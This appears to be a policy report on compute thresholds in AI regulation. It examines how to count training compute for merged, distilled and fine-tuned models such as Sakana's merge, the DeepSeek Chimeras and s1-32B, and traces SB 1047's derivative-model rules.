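### Sakana AI's Japanese maths model

Most people who merge models use trial and error to choose how much weight to give each one. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They started with a Japanese model and two English maths models, all with 7 billion parameters and all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Their recipe combined TIES-Merging with DARE and had only six numbers to set, two for each model. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 settings, scored each resulting model on 1,069 maths problems translated into Japanese, and used the better settings to propose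 new ones. Akiba and colleagues then tested the best model on 250 other problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B (Japanese parent) | 9.6% |
| WizardMath 7B (maths parent) | 18.4% |
| Abel 7B (maths parent) | 30.0% |
| TIES merge with standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE-TIES merge with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning one parent on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
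| Merge found by the search | 52.0% |

An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, so the maths models lost marks for failing to reason in Japanese as well as for wrong numbers. The merged model probably gained most by combining skills that its parent models already had. It still scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which got 50.4%.

Mencattini and colleagues estimate that scoring the 1,000 candidates took about 4 × 10^18 operations, or roughly 270 tokens per answer, which is plausible for school maths. Further pre-training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, one step in making the Japanese parent, took about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, a thousand times as many. The search looks larger when measured in chip time. An H100 at 40% utilisation could perform 4 × 10^18 operations in three hours, but Mencattini and colleagues expect the whole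 search to take over a month on one Nvidia 4090, a chip for gaming computers. Most of the difference arises because chips generate text inefficiently.

The search is coming to need less compute. Mencattini and colleagues score each candidate on a small sample of problems and statistically estimate its performance on the rest, which cuts the count to 7.7 × 10^16. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial, also needs far fewer trials when only the mixing weights have to be chosen.

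The TIES merge, the DARE-TIES merge and the merge found by the search have the same parents, so their cumulative compute differs by less than 0.1%. But their scores range from 4.4% to 52.0%, so a regulator can't tell whether a merge worked even from a careful count of the operations behind it.

### Two fine-tunes of one base

Llama 3.3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, and DeepSeek's distilled version added about 5 × 10^21. Suppose another company has fine-tuned the same Llama for programming with 10^23 operations, and a start-up averages the two models. Leaving teacher models aside, the start-up could count in three ways:

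| What the rule counts | Calculation | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents' cumulative totals | 2 × (6.3 × 10^24) + 5 × 10^21 + 10^23 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Each training run once | 6.3 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^21 + 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Only the merging | 3 × (70 × 10^9) | 2.1 × 10^11 | No |

Adding the parents' totals counts Llama's pre-training twice. For n fine-tunes of one base, the sum is too high by n − 1 times the base's compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations. If a developer averaged 14 fine-tunes of that model, adding up their compute would give just over 10^25 operations, but the merged model would still have 8 billion parameters and run on a laptop.

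Counting each run once is the most defensible rule, because Llama's pre-training happened only once and averaging two copies of the resulting weights doesn't add to what the merged model learned from it. The European Commission (2025) includes the compute used to produce merged weights in its guidelines on the AI Act. Its annex on counting doesn't mention shared bases, but "cumulative" compute most naturally means operations actually performed.

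Counting only the compute used for merging would open a large loophole. A company could make ten copies of a base, train each on different data with 9 × 10^24 operations, average them, and report only the averaging, which takes less than a trillion operations for most models. The accounting principles of Casper and colleagues would prevent this by counting all ten training runs, because the company ran them itself. They would still exempt a start-up that merged other people's free models.

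To count each training run once, developers would need a record of every model that theirs was built from, and many couldn't compile one. The models combined in a merge may themselves be merges, and the public records are often as incomplete as Llama's. Akiba and colleagues, for example, could not obtain the training data for either of the maths models they merged.

### The DeepSeek Chimeras

A German company, TNG Technology Consulting, has merged models nearly a hundred times as large as Sakana's. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined R1 with V3-0324, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. Both were built from the same pre-trained V3. The version they released, R1T Chimera, combines R1's routed experts, the sub-networks that hold most of the parameters, with everything else from V3-0324, and had no further training.

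In their tests, the Chimera performed about as well as R1 while writing 40% fewer tokens. That result looks weaker on a broader set of tests. *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, the Hugging Face model card for TNG's next merge, reports that the first Chimera scored 58.3% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 70.0% for R1.

Klagges and colleagues also varied R1's share in a simple weighted average of the two models. All the mixtures worked. When R1's share was at least 50.4%, the merged model usually separated its reasoning from its answer as R1 does, and below that it generally didn't. A tiny change in R1's share can therefore switch on a behaviour without any training.

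TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes R1T2, released in July 2025, which adds a third parent, the updated R1-0528. R1T2 scored 82.3% on AIME 2024, above R1 (79.8%) and V3-0324 (59.4%) but below R1-0528 (91.4%).

Whether R1T2 crosses the European threshold of 10^25 operations depends on the counting rule. Its three parents all include V3's training, which took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Adding up the parents' totals counts that training three times, which gives 1.02 × 10^25 before any of the later training. Counting it once gives about 3.5 × 10^24 with R1's reasoning training included, plus whatever DeepSeek used for the two updates. The total would reach 10^25 only if those updates took 6.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as V3's training.

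TNG's model card advises EU users to check that they comply with the AI Act or stop using the model after 1 August 2025. The card mentions only "strict new guidelines", so the advice may be unrelated to the compute count. Still, the advice shows that a company can pass a legal question on to its users without doing any training.

The Chimeras also use only some of R1's parameters. DeepSeek trained all of R1's parameters together, so nobody can sensibly assign a share of the operations to the ones the Chimeras use. Counting R1's full training run is simpler, and here it overstates the total by at most 10^23 operations.

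### When the parts stay separate

Some products use several models without combining their weights. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of an image generator built around CLIP, an image-understanding model from OpenAI. The generator's text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers. Guided by those numbers, the denoising model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Appenzeller and Perault ask whether a regulator would add the cost of training each part to the developer's own costs.

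The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes models trained together from models that only work side by side, but an image generator with a borrowed encoder doesn't fit either category well. The developer may leave the encoder unchanged, but trains the denoising model to respond to it, and neither part can turn a prompt into a picture alone. That is a good reason to treat the pair as one model and count the training compute of both.

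Whether to count a text encoder's compute rarely matters when the encoder is small. The European Commission's annex gives the example of an image model with 1 billion parameters that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or about 10^23 operations. The calculation adds nothing for a text encoder, but it is meant to illustrate the arithmetic and doesn't settle whether the law requires counting one. An encoder would need about 99 times as much compute as the image model to bring the pair to 10^25 operations. But if the developer used Llama 3.3 70B to read the prompts, the total would rise to 6.4 × 10^24, and less than 2% of it would be the developer's own.

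The case for adding up training compute is much weaker when several language models answer the same question and a judge model picks the best answer. Suppose a start-up sends each question to three companies' models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, and uses a judge trained with 10^24. The sum is 1.3 × 10^25, although no single model comes near the threshold and the start-up trained none of them. Casper and colleagues define an AI model as a trained neural structure and an AI system as one or more models combined with other software. By those definitions, the start-up has a system of four models, with no fifth model whose training could be measured. If a law added up the compute of all four, the start-up could fall below the threshold by dropping one of the three companies' models.

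The system may still be more capable than any of its parts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite an experiment in which having a code model write ten times as many answers to each maths problem improved the results about as much as using five times the training compute. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per request can replace about 100 times the training compute, and they would add the equivalent training compute to a model's total. This would reflect a judged system's abilities more closely than the sum of its suppliers' training runs. It would also require regulators to know how much computing each request uses, which the developer can change at any time.

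Appenzeller and Perault group mixture-of-experts models with judged systems and MergeKit merges, as several independent models working together. That description doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are parts of the model's layers. For each token, a router sends the work to 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer. DeepSeek trained the router and all the experts together, and no expert can answer a question by itself. Because one developer produced one model in one training run, there are no separate compute figures to add up. If a developer assembled the experts from separately trained models, each of those training runs would count once, as in a merge.

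### Pistillo and Villalobos's adjustments

Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to account for the compute that developers save by starting from an existing model, and they propose a figure for each of three techniques. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings.

They would count **fine-tuning** only once it passes 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. This would exempt nearly all of the 80,000 or more modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, but still cover developers who retrain a model and call it fine-tuning.

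The 15% comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fitted to pre-training runs in 2022. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in a model's prediction error at about 1%, so the error has to fall by about 2% before anyone can be 95% confident of an improvement. In the version of the law they use, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. The compute needed is therefore

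0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

This is a reasonable estimate of how much more pre-training makes a detectable difference, but it is poor evidence that smaller amounts of fine-tuning are harmless, because fine-tuning uses selected data to improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models that improved on tests after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the training compute, and they cite a method that produced large gains with 0.1% to 1%. The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 took at most about 3%.

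There is better support for counting fine-tuning above the line. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model by continuing the pre-training of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and then applying RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that prediction error on the company's own code fell steadily throughout the continued pre-training. In a smaller experiment, lower error after this kind of training predicted better results from RL.

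Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base. The newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the model's total compute. If so, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as the base did, far more than 15%. The total would exceed 10^25 operations if Moonshot had used more than 1.5 × 10^24 to train the base. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, that is about 7.8 trillion training tokens, roughly half as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

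Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rule wouldn't burden small organisations, because training with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million and 15% of that is $15 million. This argument holds only near the American threshold. A base of 8.7 × 10^24 operations would reach the European threshold with 15% more, and at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation the extra training would cost about $1.8 million, which many start-ups can raise. They also write that the rule would bring models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold, but fine-tuning such a model with another 15% brings it only to 1.7 × 10^25. Its developer would have to add more than five times the original compute to reach 10^26.

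**Model expansion** means adding new parameters to a trained model, for example by copying some of its layers, and then training the larger model. It learns faster than a model of the same size that starts from nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos take their range of 20% to 76% from several studies, including these:

| Method | Model tested | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training | Language models | Up to 22% |
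| LiGO | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
| LiGO | BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| Multi-level framework | Transformers | Up to 51.6% |
| Mango | BERT-Base | 39.2% |
| Mango | GPT-Base | 59.9% |
| Mango | DeiT-B, an image model | 76.4% |

The largest saving comes from an image model, and the language models in the table save between 22% and 60%. BERT-Base has only about 110 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. Still, several methods agree, so expansion probably saves something.

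If expansion saves 50% of training compute, an expanded model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations should match one trained from scratch with 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. A saving of only 20% would justify thresholds of 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^25.

Their estimate for **model reuse**, a saving of up to about ten times, is the least firm of the three. It covers distillation and two ways of using trained agents to speed up RL. In kickstarting, a new agent learns from older ones and may surpass them. It matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In reincarnation, developers start RL from earlier agents' work. This cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was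 to surpass it. Neither result came from training a large language model.

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos mix savings in compute with reductions in size. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher and DistilBERT is 40% smaller, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute to train, or perform as well. MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher, but that comparison is of little use unless the two perform equally well. Their most direct comparison plots the performance of distilled and ordinary language models against training compute. The best distilled models matched the ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

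One proposed remedy is for the law to cover every distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. Six people built Microsoft's Orca, which learned from GPT-4's answers, so this rule could cover very small developers. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 operations in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The lower threshold would already account for the teacher's contribution, so a regulator that also added the teacher's training compute would count that contribution twice.

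A lower threshold also doesn't settle whose compute to count. DeepSeek's distilled Llama would fall far below 10^24 if only the final fine-tuning counted, but well above it if Meta's pre-training counted too.

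## s1-32B: how much capability a few dollars of fine-tuning can add

A training-cost threshold can only identify dangerous models if dangerous abilities are expensive to produce. In early 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) reported that fine-tuning a free model on 1,000 examples, using about $14 of computing, roughly doubled its score on a difficult maths competition. Whether this undermines cost thresholds depends on where the ability came from.

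### The experiment

Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They discarded badly formatted examples and most questions that one of two Qwen models could already answer. From the rest they picked 1,000 questions covering 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples to make s1-32B. DeepSeek also used this method, called distillation, to make its Llama model, but with 800 times as many examples.

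s1-32B was also run with a technique called budget forcing. If the model begins to end its reasoning too early, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects a mistake. This takes extra computing for each answer but no extra training.

A later version, s1.1, used the same 1,000 questions but took the reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 instead of Gemini. The table combines scores from the paper and the model card on simplescaling, the project's Hugging Face account. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-preview was one of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

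| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 I | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | – | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | – | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 46.1% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
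| o1-preview | unknown | 40.0% | 37.5% | 81.4% | 75.2% |

s1-32B matched o1-preview on the older maths tests but was 16 percentage points behind in science. AIME 2025 took place after the team had trained the model, and s1-32B got only 4 of the 15 questions right, while o1-preview scored about as well as it had on AIME 2024. Some of the improvement on AIME 2024 may therefore not carry over to new problems, although the test is so short that each question is worth almost 7 percentage points.

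### Fine-tuning as a share of the base's compute

The 1,000 examples contained 4.7 million tokens, and the model trained on them five times. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for pre-training. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of them, the two totals are:

fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.7 × 10^6 × 5) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

pre-training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

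Fine-tuning s1-32B took 1.3 millionths as much compute as pre-training its base model. Estimating the compute from chip time instead gives at most 7 millionths, which assumes that the 16 H100 chips ran at their full 16-bit speed for all 26 minutes of training (6.9 chip-hours).

At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning run cost $14; at the price advertised in October 2026, it would cost $24. The $14 excludes failed experiments, the cost of Gemini's answers and the team's work in choosing the examples. Willison's *S1* repeats the popular figure of $6, which implies a price of 87 cents per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, pre-training the base model would have cost about $4.9 million.

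Neither way of counting compute would reflect the capability that fine-tuning added to s1-32B. The developer's own compute is negligible, and the cumulative total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP with or without the fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute would apply only if the fine-tuning run were more than 100,000 times as large.

### How much the choice of examples mattered

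To find out what the selection contributed, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same base model on other sets of examples and tested the resulting models without budget forcing.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject | 26.7% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 with the longest reasoning | 33.3% | 59.6% |
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
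| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 58.1% |

Choosing the 1,000 examples only for variety left the AIME score the same as the base model's before fine-tuning. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, or about $790, and got one more AIME question right than training on the chosen 1,000. Spending 56 times as much on training improved the score less than choosing the examples well did, and a rule based on compute or its cost doesn't measure how well the examples were chosen.

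DeepSeek's distilled version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gives similar evidence. Its final training run took roughly 370 to 550 times as much compute as s1-32B's, estimated by the method used above for DeepSeek's Llama model. The DeepSeek model did better on AIME 2024, but s1.1 scored about 14 percentage points higher on AIME 2025 and slightly higher on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

### Did the base already have the ability?

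Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen had learned to reason during pre-training and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) revisits the experiment and makes a stronger claim, that post-training can't bring out any ability a model didn't acquire in pre-training. If that is right, the developer of the base model is responsible for nearly all the capability, and regulators can concentrate on that developer.

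The ablations fit this explanation. If the examples had taught the model much mathematics, 59 times as many should have taught it a lot more. Alibaba had also already trained the base model, Qwen2.5, on maths. Pre-training included the training data of Alibaba's specialised maths model, and fine-tuning used over a million examples, including step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

Research on RL provides stronger evidence. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the bases overtook them on every benchmark when given enough attempts. On one maths test, a base with 32 billion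 parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in a school maths test, they found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base had solved.

One of the RL-trained models tested came from the same pre-trained Qwen model as s1-32B, and its base caught up on AIME 2024 too. So the base could probably already solve many of the problems s1-32B solved, but only occasionally.

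However, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, can pass on new ways of reasoning from the teacher and widen the range of problems the student can solve. Since s1-32B is a distilled model, their results on RL can't show that all its ability was already in the base. The difference between s1-32B and s1.1 also suggests that the teacher matters. Changing only the source of the reasoning raised the AIME 2025 score from 4 correct answers to 9, though it made no difference on AIME 2024.

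Even for RL, the limit may not be permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to the training method, which gives a model no reward to learn from on problems it never solves in practice. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get past this.

s1-32B most plausibly got its mathematical knowledge from its Qwen base and learned a more reliable way of using it from the teacher model. The 4.7 million tokens used for fine-tuning can hold little new knowledge compared with the 18 trillion used to train the base. But greater reliability can still increase risk when users can't check the answers. Someone who wants working code can run the base hundreds of times and test every answer automatically, whereas a user with no way of checking gains little from a model that is right once in a hundred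 attempts and much more from one that is usually right.

### When small budgets work

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that training early models to reason raised their scores on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME about as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have. If the same were true of s1-32B, it would perform on those tests like a model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, although it was actually trained with about a third of the threshold amount.

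*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports similar results with limited training. It used a method called LoRA, freezing the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and training a small add-on equal to 4.24% of them. On several reasoning tests, the result came close to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Compute falls far less than the number of trained parameters, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. The main saving comes from not calculating changes to the frozen parameters, which removes at most about a third of the operations.

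*ReasonCACHE* (2026) describes a way to improve a model's reasoning without changing its parameters. A developer trains a block of stored context and attaches it to the model. This fits the view that much of the ability is already in the base model. A law that applies only to developers who change a model's parameters would not cover a developer who used only this method.

The cost of expertise may be falling too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do the whole job of post-training. Each agent gets a base model, internet access and ten hours on one H100, about $20 of compute, and must find its own data and write its own training code. An agent that could do this well would replace much of the skilled work that the $14 figure leaves out.

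But cheap fine-tuning often achieves little. *RELIC* (2025) gave models the rules of an invented language and asked whether a string of symbols belonged to it. Fine-tuning Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on examples of this task made no statistically significant difference. The examples gave only the correct answers, without reasoning, so they offered less help than s1-32B's. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) studies models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concludes that a very small budget is better spent on a general model than on one that already specialises in maths.

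Fine-tuning that improves one ability can also weaken others. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, the model often did worse on two simpler coding tests when all its parameters were trained on reasoning examples than when only the small add-on was trained. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models heavily fine-tuned for formal reasoning did worse on general language tasks.

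Knowledge seems especially hard to add this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, some with the same "Wait" technique, and found that longer reasoning didn't reliably help on questions that depend on knowing facts. This limits what regulators can infer about risk from s1-32B. Its largest gains were in competition maths, where answers can be worked out by reasoning for longer, and tasks that depend on specialist facts may benefit much less.

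### The falling cost of a given capability

Pre-training is also getting more efficient, so a threshold that matches a dangerous level of capability today will be too high later. The most cited estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all of roughly three- or fourfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training contributes a further threefold a year, bringing the total to ninefold.

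Some recent estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It finds a median rate of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

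Chips are getting cheaper as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Combining the two trends shows what would happen over two years to a capability that now takes 10^26 operations and $140 million:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
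| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7 million |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | $630,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | $18,000 |

The range is far too wide for legislators to use in scheduling future thresholds. Researchers often have to guess a model's training compute, and few models reach the same level of capability at different times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measures the improvement in capability at a fixed amount of compute, but its estimates still differ by a factor of 16.

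Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. Switching from an older design to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. If they are right, a start-up that trains a small model from scratch gets only part of the saving, but one that fine-tunes an open-weight model benefits from the efficiency gains at the scale where the original developer trained it.

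Distillation also makes the savings depend on other companies' spending, because someone has to pay to train the teacher model first. Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress, and cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments must lower a compute threshold as efficiency improves, and that compute-based rules would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But lowering the threshold to track a fixed level of capability makes it harder to keep sparing small companies. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^24 within two years to keep covering the same capability. A run of that size would then cost about $630,000, which many start-ups could afford.

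### Whether to regulate those who modify models

If cheap modifications can matter, regulators must decide who is responsible for them. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Cambridge University Press), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare rules for the original developer, rules for those who modify its models, and a lighter approach based on voluntary guidance and liability for harm. They conclude that rules for the original developer will be necessary, and that rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise risk unacceptably.

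Original developers are few and usually well funded. They can test how a model behaves after modification, leave a safety margin and warn others about dangerous changes. There are thousands of modifiers, including students, hospitals, start-ups and large companies. Rules for all of them would be costly to enforce and could drive small firms out of the market. Many modifiers also can't assess a model properly because they know too little about how the original developer trained it.

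But rules for original developers leave gaps. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards at low cost, sometimes unintentionally, while leaving its abilities largely intact. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the parent from doing. Many possible controls, such as monitoring customers' fine-tuning, don't work for open-weight models. Williams and colleagues admit that confirmed cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, so they recommend guidance for modifiers and close monitoring before any binding rules.

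One proposal is that binding rules, if they prove necessary, should start with modifiers of models that the law already covers. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reason to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

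For the compute sign, they suggest starting with a very high threshold, for example 10% of the one for original models. In the EU that would be 10^24 operations, over 200,000 times as many as fine-tuning s1-32B took, so only the other signs could identify a modification like this one. If the law covered only models above a compute threshold, none of the signs would be applied to s1-32B, because its base model is below both the European and American thresholds.

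### The reply that a threshold is only a first filter

For cases like s1-32B, Heim and Koessler answer that compute should be used only to select models for testing, and that the tests should include fine-tuning. The low cost of s1-32B partly supports them, because if a modification costs $14, the base model's developer can afford to try hundreds of variations before release. They also propose leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count, which makes no difference here because increasing the total by 1.3 millionths would not change any model's classification.

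On this reply, the threshold doesn't measure the risk of the modified model. The evaluations do, and a base below the threshold may never get them. Evaluations will clear the harmless models that the threshold flags, but a dangerous model that it misses won't be evaluated. Falling compute requirements make such misses more likely unless the threshold falls too.

Testing before release also can't cover training methods and teacher models that don't yet exist. Alibaba published its report on Qwen2.5 in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following month, so nobody testing Qwen2.5 for that report could have trained it on R1's reasoning, as the s1 team later did to make s1.1. By then anyone could have a copy of the base model, and Alibaba couldn't recall it.

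## California's SB 1047: a fixed line for fine-tuned models

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its drafters had to decide how much someone could change a model before that person, rather than the original developer, became responsible for it. The first versions had no workable test. In June the drafters set the limit as a percentage, and the final bill used a fixed amount instead: at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, costing more than $10 million. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so no developer ever had to apply the rule.

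### From no test to a percentage

The April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models that performed as well. It defined a derivative model as any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model, and the bill placed nearly all the duties on the developer of the original model.

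On a literal reading, a model remained a derivative of the original no matter how much further training it received. If a company released a model trained with 10^26 operations and a rival trained it for another 10^27, the company would have supplied only about 9% of the total compute. Yet before releasing its own model, the company would have had to judge whether someone might use such a derivative to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

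Companies that publish their models' parameters can't control what others do with them, so even the bill's supporters considered this a serious problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called it the biggest problem with the early version. He had proposed a fix much like the one Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, adopted on June 5.

Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuners could not apply this test without information about the original's compute. The text therefore required a developer that gave others access to a model in a form they could fine-tune to provide enough information for them to work out whether they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz summarized this duty as telling people the number of operations so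 that they could divide by four. A developer could arguably have met it by publishing only the result of that division.

The 25% test left a gap. A model above 25% was no longer a derivative, but it became a "covered model", which gave its developer separate duties, only if it met the main definition of more than 10^26 operations. The text didn't specify whether those operations included the original developer's. Suppose a firm added 3 × 10^25 operations to a base trained with 1.1 × 10^26, an increase of 27%. If only the firm's own compute counted, the new model was neither a derivative nor a covered model, and no developer was responsible for it under the bill.

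The June 5 text also dropped the alternative test based on performance and added a cost condition to the main definition. To meet that definition, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices.

### From a percentage to a fixed number

Later in June, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold. Under the amendments set out in its analysis, *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. This closed the gap, because the new model no longer had to meet the main definition separately.

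The amendments closed another loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties, even if the original developer had made them. A developer could have copied its own model to different machines and claimed the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

The committee gave no reason for dropping the percentage, but a fixed number is easier to apply because a fine-tuner needs to count only its own operations. The same amendments removed the duty to inform fine-tuners. Fine-tuners would still have needed to know whether the base was a covered model, but in most cases they could have found out, because the bill would eventually have required developers of covered models to publish a redacted safety protocol.

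The two tests give similar results for a base just above 10^26 operations and very different ones for larger bases. The costs below use the standard conversion of $2 per chip-hour at 40% utilisation.

| Base model's compute | Fine-tuning needed under the 25% test | Cost | Fixed line as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $35 million | 30% |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | $140 million | 7.5% |
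| 1 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $351 million | 3% |

On these assumptions, reaching the fixed threshold costs $42 million whatever the size of the base model, so the threshold sorts fine-tuners by how much they spend rather than by their share of the work. With a base model trained using 10^27 operations, the percentage threshold would have let a firm spend $300 million on modifying the model and still leave the original developer responsible. The EU later chose a threshold relative to the original model's training compute.

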